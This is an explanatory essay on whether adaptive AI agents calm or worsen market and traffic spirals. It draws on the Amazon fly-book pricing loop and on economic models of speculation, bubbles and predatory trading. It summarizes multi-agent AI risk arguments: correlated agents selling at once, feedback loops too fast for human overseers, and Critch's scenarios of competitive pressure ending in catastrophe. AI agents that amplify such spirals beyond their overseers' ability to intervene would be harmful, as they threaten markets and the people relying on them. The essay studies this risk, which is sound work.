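# Whether adaptive AI agents dampen or amplify destabilizing collective dynamics

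## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Collective dynamics are movements of a whole group that arise from its members reacting to one another. For example, depositors withdraw money because others are withdrawing it, and drivers leave a crowded road and crowd the next one. Software agents now make many of the choices in such groups. Some are adaptive, meaning they change their behavior in response to results or to what others do, by learning, switching rules or reasoning. People disagree about whether adaptive agents dampen destabilizing movements, making them smaller or shorter, or amplify them, making them larger, faster or longer.

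### Two booksellers

A case from April 2011 shows the kind of movement at issue without any adaptation. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) described what happened after a postdoc looked on Amazon for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Fifteen sellers offered used copies, starting at $35.54. Two offered new copies, one for $1,730,045.91 and the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, for $2,198,177.95.

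Both sellers used programs to set their prices. Once a day, the program of a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival named bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each cycle therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, an increase of nearly 27%. Ten cycles multiply the price by 10.8, enough to raise it from $2,198,177.95 to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

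Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Bordeebook's rule is odder, since it guaranteed the higher price. Eisen's guess is that bordeebook had no copy, but had a better customer rating and could buy profnath's copy to resell if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Together, the rules raised the price because their two multipliers had a product greater than 1. Given profnath's 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% has this effect, and the price climbs without limit. If both sellers had tried to undercut each other, the product would have been below 1 and the price would have fallen toward zero.

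An agent able to notice the problem would have needed little evidence, since used copies were listed on the same page. A seller in profnath's position, who has the book but no hope of selling it for a million dollars, does best by dropping to a price somebody might pay and ignoring bordeebook from then on. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with eventually noticing. On April 19 profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97. This reset the prices but may have left the pricing rules in place. With both rules still running, the climb from $134.97 back to the peak would take about 51 cycles, or a little over seven weeks.

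### Value, feedback and equilibrium

We call $23 million absurd because we compare it with another figure, which for the book is roughly the price of used copies. For a financial asset, economists use its fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth based only on its expected future payments. For example, suppose a certificate pays its holder $1 a year for ten years and then expires. Ignoring interest, its fundamental value is $10 at the start and $9 after the first payment. A bubble is a sustained rise of the price well above fundamental value, usually followed by a fall. The certificate would have a bubble if people bid it up to $15 and kept it there for a while before the price dropped.

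Most of the evidence on this dispute comes from markets, mainly because in a laboratory market the experimenter sets an asset's payments and so knows its exact value. In other settings it can be hard to measure how far a group has deviated, because nobody knows exactly where it should be. Relying on markets is a limitation, however, because they are probably the setting most favorable to the view that adaptive agents dampen instability. Traders can profit by closing a gap between price and value, but a driver who sees a traffic jam forming gets no such reward for preventing it.

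The booksellers' programs were caught in positive feedback, in which expecting or doing more of something pushes the outcome further the same way. Their pricing rules produced it, but expectations can too. Suppose a share has a fundamental value of $100, and its price goes nine-tenths of the way from $100 to whatever traders on average expect. If they expect $110, the price will be $109. Their forecast is off by only $1, so it looks accurate even though it is $10 above the share's value. If they then expect $109, the price will be $108.10, and it will slowly return toward $100 if they keep expecting the latest price. If the multiplier is 1.1 instead of nine-tenths, an expectation of $110 produces a price of $111, then $112.10, and the price moves further and further from $100. Whether positive feedback dies out or runs away depends on whether the multiplier is below or above 1, as it did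 for the book.

Under negative feedback, acting on a shared expectation makes it false. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two identical roads, each of which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every ten cars on it. If all the drivers hear that the north road will be empty and take it, their trip lasts 20 minutes while the south road stays empty.

The same roads illustrate a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. With 50 cars on each road, every trip takes 15 minutes. A driver who switches becomes the fifty-first car on the other road and takes 15.1 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch. A group could settle at a Nash equilibrium, but it may never reach one, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

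### The worry

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) devote a section of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the research charity Cooperative AI Foundation, to what they call destabilising dynamics. They argue that looking for equilibria is too static a way to study agents that keep adjusting to one another, and they propose treating the group as a dynamical system, meaning a set of equations for how some quantities change over time. With fixed agents, those quantities are the agents' actions and the state of their surroundings. With adaptive agents, the strategies change too, under learning rules that have their own settings, such as how fast to learn. In the booksellers' case, this would mean that the multipliers 0.9983 and 1.270589 would also change. Anyone who saw the two fixed multipliers could multiply them together and know that the price would explode, but this check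 wouldn't work if the sellers kept revising their rules.

A system with more moving parts can become unstable in more ways, and Hammond and colleagues list several. One is feedback loops, with the 2010 flash crash in the US stock market as their main example and the fly book as a comic one. They emphasize speed, because competition pushes traders to use agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them, which leaves little time to step in once a loop starts. Another danger is abrupt change, where adding a few new agents, or slightly adjusting how often agents try untested actions, shifts the whole system into a different pattern. Agents also undermine one another's training, because each learned what works against the others' earlier behavior, which has since changed.

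Adaptation can even undermine a rule meant to encourage honest bidding. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding their true value. Hammond and colleagues cite work on automatic bidders whose bids in such auctions can fail to settle at their true values. When that happens, the auction no longer produces the truthful bidding its designers chose it for.

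Their most distinctive concern is that seemingly independent agents may act alike. If a handful of leading models make the decisions for a vast number of these agents, the agents may read the same signal in the same way and all sell at once, even if each decision is reasonable on its own.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is extrapolation. Chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences lead to wholly different paths, can occur under many simple learning rules. But in February 2025 they wrote that, to their knowledge, such dynamics "have not been seen in today's frontier AI systems", and newer models have since replaced those systems. They also note that most research so far concerns small, abstract games and simple algorithms. A theorem about a program that slightly adjusts its strategy after every round does not automatically apply to a language model that can read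 a price list and notice that something has gone wrong.

Another version of the worry applies however intelligent the agents are. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that tend to continue in the same way whichever agents carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest go on and the straggler hurries to catch up, so the destination stays the same even as different people take the lead. Critch thinks competition among companies can work like this. A company that slows down to be careful falls behind, others take over its role, and the pressure to produce faster continues. Making one agent wiser may then change little beyond who does what. Critch builds stories on this idea that end in human extinction, but these are not evidence. The structural point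 is more modest and also applies to the book. As long as bordeebook's cost was profnath's price, any reseller in bordeebook's place, clever or not, had to charge more than profnath. Critch adds that some of these processes are good, since a group can be just as persistent in keeping to a safe course.

### The sceptical reply

The reply is that neither bookseller's program had any concept of what a textbook costs, of a buyer, or of the other program. An agent that knew these things would end the spiral early, because selling the book is in its own interest. On this view, the famous accidents of automation happened because the programs involved did not understand their situation, so those accidents are poor evidence about agents that can.

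Adaptive agents may also go beyond self-restraint and reduce price swings, because doing so can be profitable. When a price strays from value, traders can profit by buying what is underpriced or selling what is overpriced, and their trades push the price back. Milton Friedman made the classic version of this argument about currency speculators. Better agents should find these opportunities sooner and leave smaller ones behind. By the same reasoning, agents that make the swings worse should lose money and, as a result, influence.

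The reply's most far-reaching argument is about foresight. People hand large decisions to software only when they think it competent. An agent competent enough to run a trading desk or a power grid should also be able to predict that its dealings with similar agents may end in disaster, and if it serves its owner faithfully, it will warn them. A catastrophe that surprises everyone therefore requires agents that are, oddly, good enough for people to trust them with everything yet poor at forecasting the outcome that matters most. Where only a few firms or governments own the agents, reliable warnings would also give those owners a motive and a chance to agree on limits.

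This is a serious argument, and the bookseller case supports it. It is weakest where it infers competence at this particular task from general competence. An owner who has seen a system do well at twenty tasks may assume it will do well at the twenty-first without testing it, especially if a rival is about to deploy. The argument also combines at least four separate claims under "intelligent agents will stop it."

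### Four claims in one

Intelligence can dampen a spiral only if the agents notice it, gain by stopping it, have the means to stop it, and do not all correct at once. Each condition can hold in one setting and fail in another, so each needs its own evidence. If one fails, the agents' intelligence does not guarantee that they will dampen the spiral, though they will not necessarily make it worse.

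It was easy to see that the book was mispriced, because copies at $35.54 were listed alongside copies at $2 million. Mispricing is much harder to notice in the share market sketched above, where traders expect $110 and get $109, because everyone's forecasts are nearly right. An agent that judges its beliefs by how well they predict tomorrow's price will find little to correct. It needs an independent estimate of the shares' value to see the problem.

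An agent that does notice the pattern may still have reasons not to help stop it. Eisen worked out both sellers' rules to several decimal places, and then he and his friends began to think about how to exploit them. A trader who recognizes a bubble can sell at once, or can buy today in the hope of selling at a higher price next week. The pressure is greater in a bank run. A depositor may know that the bank was sound this morning, but if everyone else is withdrawing, the bank will fail anyway and anyone who stays will lose their money, so a depositor who understands this has a reason to withdraw too.

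The means to act can be money, time or authority. If bordeebook really had no copy, it could not have brought the price down by itself, because it would have lost money on every order by charging less than profnath. A trader betting against an overpriced share has to stay solvent until the price turns. Authority may not be enough without good information. Critch imagines two countries that have each promised to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, people stand between the detection system and the weapons. When the system malfunctions, they believe it and follow their instructions, and the war happens just as it does in the version without them.

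The remaining danger is that everyone corrects at once, as the example of the two roads shows. Suppose that yesterday 60 drivers took the north road, which took 16 minutes, and 40 took the south road, which took 14, and that all 60 northern drivers learn this. Moving south is sensible for any one of them, but if all 60 move, the south road has 100 cars and takes 20 minutes, and tomorrow the same reasoning sends everyone north. Each of the 60 noticed the imbalance, stood to gain by correcting it and was free to do so, yet together they turned a small imbalance into the largest possible one. They didn't know what the others would do, which economists call strategic uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts. Ten of the 60 should move, but a driver can't tell from the traffic report whether to be one of the ten. If each moved with a probability of one in six, about ten would go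 and the roads would come close to balance. Sixty copies of one program that always picks yesterday's faster road would all move together, so they would never reach that balance, however accurate their information.

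## The theory of stabilizing speculation and its limits

Friedman argued that speculators calm prices in his 1953 essay *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates*. Most governments at the time fixed the price of their currency, and many economists had concluded from the 1930s that speculators would make a free price swing wildly. Tavlas (2023), in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates in 1953 and 1969*, ranks the essay among the most influential of that era on exchange rates. Friedman answered the fear of speculators in one sentence, which Hart and Kreps (1986) quote in *Price Destabilizing Speculation*. He wrote that calling speculation destabilizing is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money", since they could destabilize a currency only by selling it when it is cheap and buying it when it is expensive.

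Suppose a currency would alternate between 90 cents and $1.10 without speculators. Those who buy at the bottom and sell at the top might narrow the range to between 93 cents and $1.07, and they earn 14 cents a unit. Those who do the opposite might widen it to between 87 cents and $1.13, and they lose 26 cents a unit each time. Before long they have no money left to trade with. The argument rests on five premises:

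1. Speculators profit only by buying at a lower price than the one at which they later sell.
2. A price that is lower than a later price is also low compared with its usual level.
3. Buying at low prices and selling at high ones narrows the swings.
4. Traders who see a mispricing have the money and the patience to correct it.
5. Traders who widen the swings lose money, and their losses drive them out.

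The first, which looks true by definition, leaves out dividends and other income from holding an asset, and these turn out to matter. Each of the others can fail.

### Buying after the turn

Baumol (1957), in *Speculation, Profitability, and Stability*, gave a counterexample to the claim that profitable speculation must be stabilizing. Its speculators cannot recognize a trough or a peak until it has passed, so they buy once the price has begun to rise and sell once it has begun to fall. Suppose a price goes from 90 to 95, 105 and 110, then back through 105 and 95 to 90. The speculators buy at 95 on the way up, sell at 105 on the way down, and make 10 per cycle. But their trades speed up both the rise and the fall. If other traders respond to how fast the price is moving, the faster rise can lead to a higher peak.

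Baumol used "stabilizing" to mean reducing the frequency and size of price fluctuations. He complained that earlier writers had used static analysis for a question about how prices move over time. He left it to evidence to settle whether profitable speculation usually destabilizes prices.

Economists argued about the example for years, beginning with Telser and Baumol's exchange in *A theory of speculation relating profitability and stability* (1959). Hart and Kreps later judged this and similar examples inconclusive because each one needs either a few speculators large enough to move the market or ordinary traders with irrational expectations. In the cycle above, ordinary traders keep selling at 95 even though they have seen the price rise soon afterward many times.

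Michael Farrell looked for the exact conditions under which Friedman was right. Lien summarizes the result in *Profitable Speculation and Linear Excess Demand*. If ordinary traders' demand depends only on the current price and falls as that price rises, profitable speculation over two periods must stabilize prices. Over three or more periods, this is guaranteed only if demand is linear in price. Lien found problems with Farrell's proof, and in a companion paper, *Speculation and Price Stability Under Uncertainty*, gave an example in which uncertainty makes a destabilizing plan optimal for speculators even when demand is linear. Friedman's claim is therefore correct for a rather special kind of market. The assumption that demand depends only on the current price excludes trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising and are the traders one would most want speculators to counteract.

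### Buying before a rise

Hart and Kreps modeled a market in which everyone is rational and has the same information, and no speculator is large enough to move the price alone. They noted that speculators buy when the price is likely to rise, which need not be when it is low.

Each period yields 100 units of a crop such as wheat. In 99 periods out of 100, consumers pay $10 a unit. In the other, an emergency such as a famine makes them willing to pay $1,000. A warning precedes every emergency, but only 10% of warnings are followed by one. Speculators can store up to 50 units, of which two-fifths spoil. When a warning comes in a normal period, they buy 50 units for $500. The 30 units that survive sell for $30,000 if the emergency follows and for at most $300 if it doesn't. The purchase is sensible because the expected revenue is over $3,200, but it loses money nine times out of ten.

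The speculators' buying does not change the $10 price, and in this market they store too little wheat to lower the price in an emergency. But in about 8% of periods, after a false alarm with no new warning, they sell their 30 stored units on top of the fresh 100, and the price drops to $9. Without speculators, the price would never have fallen below $10.

Hart and Kreps acknowledge that they chose the demand curves to get a stark result. With more ordinary curves, the stored wheat would also make the emergency less severe. They still think the pattern is realistic, because newspapers announce far more upheavals than occur. Speculators may then smooth the rare large change while adding many small fluctuations with no apparent cause. A less stable price is not always worse, since consumers in the example benefit from sometimes getting wheat for $9.

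Hart and Kreps also asked how much foresight speculators would need to avoid destabilizing prices. Their test was lenient, requiring only that the lowest price with speculators be no lower than the lowest price without them. Speculation passes when demand in each period is independent of the last and speculators know nothing about the future. It also passes, or comes arbitrarily close, when speculators can see far enough ahead. But for any fixed number of periods of perfect foresight, Hart and Kreps could construct a market in which speculation fails. Going from no foresight to some can therefore make prices less stable. A program that forecasts better than its predecessor will not necessarily stabilize prices, even if all its forecasts are right.

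The effect of speculation also depends on how long shocks last. *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation* (1993) gives one example in which monetary shocks pass quickly, and speculators steady the exchange rate by buying currencies that are temporarily weak. In another, the shocks persist and speculators destabilize the rate.

### Noise trader risk

Traders who see a gap between price and value may not trade enough to close much of it. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, showed this in a model with no uncertainty about value. Two assets pay the same fixed dividend forever. One is safe, because anyone can exchange it for 1 unit of cash at any time. The other exists in a fixed quantity, and its fundamental value is also 1. A share μ of the traders are noise traders, who do not trade on information about value. The rest are arbitrageurs, who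 try to profit from mispricing and have rational expectations, meaning that their forecasts match what the model produces. Everyone buys in one period and must sell in the next.

Each period the noise traders overestimate the next price by ρₜ, which varies randomly around an average of ρ̄ with variance σ². The price of the second asset is then

pₜ = 1 + μ(ρₜ − ρ̄)/(1 + r) + μρ̄/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

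where r is the dividend, which is also the return on the safe asset, and γ measures how much traders dislike risk.

The 1 is the fundamental value. The second term raises the price when today's noise traders are more optimistic than usual, and raises it more when there are more of them. The third term reflects their average optimism, which is divided by r because it will also hold the price up in every later period. The last term lowers the price to compensate today's buyers for risk, since they must sell at a price that depends on the unpredictable mood of next period's noise traders.

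In an example with the value scaled up to $100, half the traders are noise traders and r is 10%. The noise traders overestimate the next price by $4 on average, with a standard deviation of $2, and γ is 2, which is extreme risk aversion chosen to make the effect easy to see. Average optimism adds $20 to the price and the risk discount subtracts $33, so the asset sells for about $87 on average, although it pays exactly what the $100 asset pays.

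An arbitrageur who buys at $87 knows that the asset is worth $100, but has to sell it next period, when noise traders may be even more pessimistic. Because a larger position would lose more if the price fell further, arbitrageurs stop buying well before the gap closes. A trader who never had to sell could close it completely. Such a trader would sell the safe asset short, borrowing it and selling it for $100, then buy the cheap asset for $87 and keep the $13 difference. The dividends from the cheap asset would cover those owed on the borrowed one forever. Traders with long but limited lives bet more heavily than those who must sell next period, but less than those who never have to sell, because a longer life lets them collect more dividends and gives them more chances to sell at a good price.

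De Long and colleagues apply the model to closed-end funds, which own a portfolio of shares and issue a fixed number of shares of their own. The portfolio's market value is public, yet the funds' shares have often sold for much less, with discounts of 20–30% in the early 1970s. These discounts narrow sharply when a fund announces that it will let holders redeem their shares at the portfolio's value. This fits the model, because an arbitrageur then knows when the gap will close. Other explanations, such as the cost of paying the fund's managers, also imply a smaller discount once holders can leave. Still, the funds show that a gap between share price and portfolio value can last even when it is public.

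### Whether destabilizing traders disappear

The noise traders in this model move the price away from value and buy at higher prices, on average, than those at which they sell. On Friedman's account they should lose out to the arbitrageurs. But De Long and colleagues calculate the average difference between a noise trader's earnings and an arbitrageur's as

ρ̄ − (1 + r)²(ρ̄² + σ²)/(2γμσ²)

and this can be positive. The first ρ̄ is what optimists gain by holding more of an asset that pays well for its price. Against this, ρ̄² represents the cost of bidding up what they buy, and the σ² beside it represents the loss from bad timing that Friedman had in mind, since noise traders buy most when other noise traders are buying. The denominator shrinks both losses. It grows with the risk that noise traders create, which discourages arbitrageurs from betting against them.

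In the example above, noise traders gain $4 and lose about $3 per period, so they end up almost $1 ahead. They lose money on their purchases and sales, but the dividends more than make up for it. Noise traders come out ahead only if they are moderately optimistic, which here means an average error between about $0.67 and $5.94. Pessimists never come out ahead, and extreme optimists pay too much.

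Earning more on average doesn't guarantee survival, as De Long and colleagues acknowledge. A strategy that multiplies a trader's money by either 1.8 or 0.4, with equal chances, gains 10% on average, but one good period and one bad one leave the trader with 72% of the original sum. Almost everyone who keeps using it ends up poor, while a lucky few become very rich. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) presents a later model in which traders who misjudge risk can end up with a large share of all wealth with a probability close to one. But the model assumes that these traders don't affect prices, so it doesn't settle whether destabilizing traders survive.

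The 1990 paper instead models survival through imitation, with a few newcomers each period choosing a strategy based on how earlier traders did. If they copy the strategy that earned the highest return and dividends are certain, noise traders either take over or vanish, depending on whether their share starts above or below a threshold. If newcomers copy by returns but dividends are uncertain, noise traders' expected long-run share stays above zero. If newcomers consider risk as well as return, noise traders dwindle to almost nothing. De Long and colleagues find copying by returns more realistic, since investors often mistake a risk that paid off for skill. They also note that new noise traders may keep arriving even if nobody imitates the existing ones.

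So the market selects for traders who earn money and attract more of it, whether or not they destabilize prices, and this selection can take a long time. The wheat speculators make nearly all their profit from an event with a 1% chance per period. Hart and Kreps calculate that if a period is a year, the chance of seeing no such event in 108 years is about 34%. An investor choosing among speculators by their records could easily dismiss a sound strategy.

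### Investors who withdraw after losses

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from the fact that most professional arbitrageurs manage other people's money. Their clients cannot easily check the strategy, so they judge it by past results. A loss could mean bad luck, a mispricing that has widened, or an incompetent manager, so it is rational for clients to withdraw some money, even though a wider mispricing makes the trade more attractive.

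The model has three periods. The figures are from Shleifer and Vishny's own example, converted to millions of dollars. An asset is worth $100 million, and everyone will know this in period 3. In period 1, pessimistic noise traders will spend only $70 million on it. Arbitrageurs manage $20 million and invest all of it, so the price is $90 million and they own 22.2% of the asset. In period 2, the noise traders either correct their mistake or become more pessimistic and cut their spending to $60 million. If they cut their spending, the price is $60 million plus whatever the arbitrageurs can still invest, but that amount depends on the arbitrageurs' losses, which depend on the price.

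Shleifer and Vishny assume that for each dollar lost, clients withdraw another 20 cents. Solving the two equations together gives a price of $76.4 million and remaining funds of $16.4 million. The noise traders cut their spending by $10 million, but the price fell by $13.6 million. The same equations show what other clients would bring about:

| Clients' response to losses | Funds in period 2 | Price in period 2 | Share of asset held |
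|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all the money lost | $20.0m | $80.0m | 25.0% |
| Do nothing | $17.1m | $77.1m | 22.2% |
| Withdraw 20 cents per dollar lost | $16.4m | $76.4m | 21.4% |
| Withdraw $1 per dollar lost | $12.0m | $72.0m | 16.7% |

At a price of $76.4 million, anyone who buys and waits one period earns 31%, compared with the 11% available in period 1 to those who held until the end. The arbitrageurs know this but sell anyway. They still keep the price above the $60 million that noise traders alone would pay, so they are not destabilizing in the sense of making the mispricing worse than it would be without them. But they support the price least when the mispricing is largest. Shleifer and Vishny note that this is compatible with Friedman's argument, since their arbitrageurs make money and move prices toward value on average.

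In this example, arbitrageurs keep some cash in reserve if the chance that pessimism deepens is above 35%. At 50%, they invest only $17.4 million in period 1, which lowers that period's price to $87.4 million. If pessimism then deepens, they can use the reserve to buy more of the asset in period 2, and the price is $77.7 million instead of $76.4 million.

The result depends on nobody else stepping in. A few arbitrageurs with their own money could buy in period 2 and stop the fall, so the others would not have to sell. Shleifer and Vishny think outsiders will often lack the specialized knowledge to do this. Contracts can also prevent clients from withdrawing their money, and some hedge funds lock it up for one to three years, but clients dislike being stuck with a manager who may be bad. Lenders often leave faster than clients, as happened to the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in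 1998. Money that follows past results does not always do harm. If a price recovers gradually, early gains bring arbitrageurs more funds, which speeds up the rest of the recovery.

### What would bind a software agent

A program doesn't grow old or worry about its career, but its owner can still give it the short horizon that restrains De Long and colleagues' arbitrageurs. An agent instructed to maximize each day's profit has a horizon of one day. To act like a trader who never has to sell, it would need a goal that counts distant gains and money that nobody will withdraw in the meantime. The owner also decides how much risk the agent should accept. An agent that accepts more risk would close more of the gap between price and value, but would also be more likely to go broke.

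Borrowing would constrain an agent however intelligent it is. Shleifer and Vishny describe an arbitrageur who sells a contract for German government bonds in Frankfurt for 245,000 marks and buys an identical one in London for 240,000. The two prices must eventually converge, so a profit of 5,000 marks is certain if the arbitrageur can hold the trade until then. But the exchanges require initial deposits of 6,500 marks, and if the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000, the exchange there demands another 5,000 immediately. An arbitrageur who cannot pay has to close the trade at a loss, even knowing that the prices would have converged. An agent can keep a reserve for such demands if its owner lets it leave money idle.

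The cost of short selling also comes from outside the agent. To bet against an overpriced share, the agent has to borrow it, usually for a fee, and put up more money if the price rises. The law or the agent's owner may forbid short selling. The agent can then sell any shares it already has and refuse to buy more, but it cannot push the price down any further.

Software might change owners' impatience more than it changes the other limits on stabilizing speculation. Clients in Shleifer and Vishny's model withdraw their money after a loss because they can't tell bad luck from lack of skill. If they knew the manager was skilled, they would have reason to stay invested when a mispricing widened and caused a loss. A program is easier to test on past data than a fund manager is, so its owner might have more confidence in it after a loss. But those tests may reveal little about how it would perform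 in a crisis unlike any in the data. An owner might also program the agent to sell automatically after losing a certain amount, which would have the same effect as a client's withdrawal. If many agents hold the same position and have similar loss limits, they will sell together.

Speculators with plenty of money and patience would still fail to stabilize some markets. The wheat speculators had plenty of money, no lenders or clients to satisfy and no need to sell short, but they made the price less stable because they acted sensibly on warnings that were usually false.

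## The theory of riding bubbles and preying on forced sellers

Speculators can make prices less stable even when their forecasts are right, if they are forecasting the behavior of other traders. A trader who knows that others will soon pay more for an asset has a reason to buy it now, whatever it is worth, and one who knows that a rival will soon have to sell has a reason to sell too.

### Buying ahead of trend followers

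*Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models speculators who trade ahead of trend followers and push the price away from value. In the group's work on noise trader risk, arbitrageurs pushed the price toward value, but not far enough.

Arnold and Brunner's *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?* (2012) gives a simplified version of the mechanism, which is the easiest to follow. Suppose an asset pays out at date 3, and at date 0 everyone expects it to pay $100. At date 1, speculators learn that it will pay $110 on average. Ordinary investors learn this at date 2. Trend followers also trade at date 2, buying half a unit for every dollar the price rose between dates 0 and 1. The other traders have to sell them these units, and because the payout is still risky, they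 supply one unit for every dollar by which the price exceeds $110.

Without speculators, nobody acts on the news at date 1 and the price stays at $100. At date 2, ordinary investors raise it to $110, the correct price. The trend followers have seen no earlier rise, so they buy nothing and the price goes no higher.

If speculators now enter the market and bid the price up to $110 at date 1, the trend followers will respond by buying 5 units at date 2, which will push the price to $115. The speculators foresee this, so they bid $115 at date 1. The trend followers will then buy 7.5 units at date 2, pushing the price to $117.50. The same reasoning keeps raising the price until it reaches $120 at both dates, where the trend followers buy 10 units and nobody can gain by buying earlier. The trend followers lose an average of $10 per unit when the asset pays out. The speculators have doubled the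 price's response to the news, and in this version even a few speculators would have the full effect.

Arnold and Brunner found that this result depends on timing. Suppose there is one more trading date before the payout, and trend followers respond only to the latest price change. Without speculators, the price reaches $110 when ordinary investors hear the news, and trend followers then push it to $115. With speculators, the price goes to $110 at once and stays there, so the peak is $5 lower. Trend followers still buy after the jump, but speculators know that these buyers will sell one date later, when the price has stopped rising. Speculators can therefore sell to them in the meantime without risk, and don't need a higher price to do it.

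If trend followers instead keep responding to old price rises, the price climbs even without speculators, from $110 to $115 to $117.50 and on toward $120. In that case, speculators take the price straight to a level it would have approached anyway, so they speed up the deviation without making it much larger in the long run.

### Knowing about a bubble and staying in it

These speculators know exactly when the trend followers will buy, but in most bubbles nobody knows when the buying will stop. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models this uncertainty and directly tests the claim that intelligent agents will stop a spiral once they notice it. The arbitrageurs in the model don't mind risk, live forever and together have enough money to end the bubble, yet it can continue even after all of them have found out about it.

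From some random moment on, overexcited investors push a share's price up faster than its value rises. The arbitrageurs discover this one after another, at a steady rate, over a period called the awareness window. None knows whether they found out early or late. The overexcited investors can absorb sales by some of the arbitrageurs without the price changing. But once the proportion of arbitrageurs who have sold reaches a level called the selling threshold, the price drops to the share's value.

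Suppose the price grows 4% a month faster than value, the awareness window lasts 20 months and the selling threshold is 80%. By month 16, when the price is 1.9 times the value, 80% of the arbitrageurs know about the bubble and could end it by selling. But in equilibrium each arbitrageur waits about 6.4 months after finding out, so the bubble bursts in month 22.4, when the one who found out in month 16 sells. By then all the arbitrageurs have known for over two months, and the price falls by 59%.

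They wait because leaving early means giving up 4% a month. Waiting pays as long as the chance of a crash in the coming month, multiplied by the size of the crash, is less than that. For the first couple of months after finding out, an arbitrageur can be sure that the crash won't come yet, since even the last to find out does so in month 20. After that, the risk grows with each month that passes. At 6.4 months it has reached about 6.8% a month, and 6.8% of 59% is 4%. In general, the bubble's share of the price when it bursts is

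β* = (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ))/λ

where g − r is the price's extra growth, η is the length of the awareness window, κ is the selling threshold and λ is the rate at which bubbles begin (1% a month in the example). If some outside event would end the bubble before it reached this size, the arbitrageurs never burst it themselves.

The bubble in this model unravels only partway. In a standard model it would unravel completely. If everyone knew the date of the crash, each trader would sell just before it, which would bring the crash forward, and so on back to the beginning. Here the process stops because an earlier crash is also a smaller one, so arbitrageurs risk less by staying in.

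The arbitrageurs also don't know how much the others know. In month 16, 80% of them know that the price is too high, but it would take until month 32 for 80% to know that 80% know. If they all found out within 5 months instead of 20, the bubble would be much smaller, bursting after 4.3 months with a 16% fall in price. Copies of one program reading the same data might all detect a bubble at nearly the same moment, so the similarity that makes agents dangerous on the two roads could help here. But a shared flaw could also make them all miss it.

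Unexpected public news can lead arbitrageurs to sell at the same time despite the gaps in what they know about one another, even if the news has nothing to do with the share's value. Suppose every arbitrageur who knows about the bubble treats such news as the cue to sell. If it arrives after month 16, enough of them sell to burst the bubble. This may be why markets sometimes react violently to minor announcements, or why one drop in price sets off another. A date that everyone knew in advance would not work, because each arbitrageur would want to sell slightly before it.

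If the signal arrives in month 10, only half of the arbitrageurs know about the bubble, and their sales don't end it. They all conclude that it is less than 16 months old, and those who sold buy back in. For a while the bubble is safer than before. A signal that comes too early can therefore prolong a bubble, and in this example no signal can end one without a price fall of at least 47%. Traders also need to agree on which signals count. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that US trade figures moved share prices in the 1980s, but in the late 1990s traders ignored them and watched the statements of Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chair.

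The weakest assumption is that the price doesn't respond to sales below the threshold. If it fell a little with each sale, arbitrageurs could work out how many others had left. Abreu and Brunnermeier expect their main results to survive in a market with enough random noise to hide this information. In *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty*, Doblas-Madrid (2012) took up this criticism and the objection that such models need irrational investors, and built a version in which everyone is rational.

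Riding a bubble also takes skill that people may not have. Isaac Newton made £3,500 on the South Sea Bubble of 1720, then bought back in and lost £20,000. Some hedge funds stayed too long in the technology bubble of the late 1990s, although their managers knew that the shares were overpriced. A better forecaster would make fewer of these timing mistakes, but in this model the best time to sell is still well after discovering that the shares are overpriced.

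### Selling alongside a forced seller

A trader who has borrowed money may have to sell when the lender demands it back. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, showed why other traders may sell first instead of buying cheaply and softening the fall in price.

In their example, two large traders hold 8 shares each, and neither can hold more than 10. Long-term investors own another 24 shares and will take more only at a lower price, so the price falls by $1 for each share the large traders sell and rises by $1 for each one they buy. The price is $116 when one of the large traders gets into difficulty and has to sell everything. The other wants to end up with 10 shares. If it simply bought 2 while the first was selling, the price would settle at $110.

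The predator does better by selling its own 8 shares at the same time as the forced seller. Together they sell 16 shares, and the price falls to $100. Once the forced seller has finished, the predator buys 10 shares and the price recovers to $110, so the earlier fall overshot by $10. The predator keeps selling even when the price is below $110 because it knows the forced seller has more shares to sell. Its last share sells for $101 on average, and it can buy that share back for $100.50.

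The forced seller receives $864 for its 8 shares. If the predator had waited for it to finish before buying anything, the seller would have received $896. The $32 difference equals the predator's profit from selling its shares and buying them back.

With several predators, each wants to buy back before the others do, and this competition limits the overshoot. The table shows what happens when a third of the large traders have to sell. In every case, the large traders together start with 16 shares and can hold up to 20.

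| Forced sellers | Predators | Lowest price | Final price | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $110.00 | $113.33 | $3.33 |
| 3 | 6 | $112.50 | $113.33 | $0.83 |
| 9 | 18 | $113.08 | $113.33 | $0.26 |

More predators therefore do less damage, as long as they compete. If they all agreed to wait for the forced sellers to finish before buying, the price would fall to $100 in every row. The same might happen if a single company's program traded for all of them. Even with a very large number of competing predators, the forced sellers raise less than they would in a secret sale, because the price drops sooner and they sell most of their shares near the bottom.

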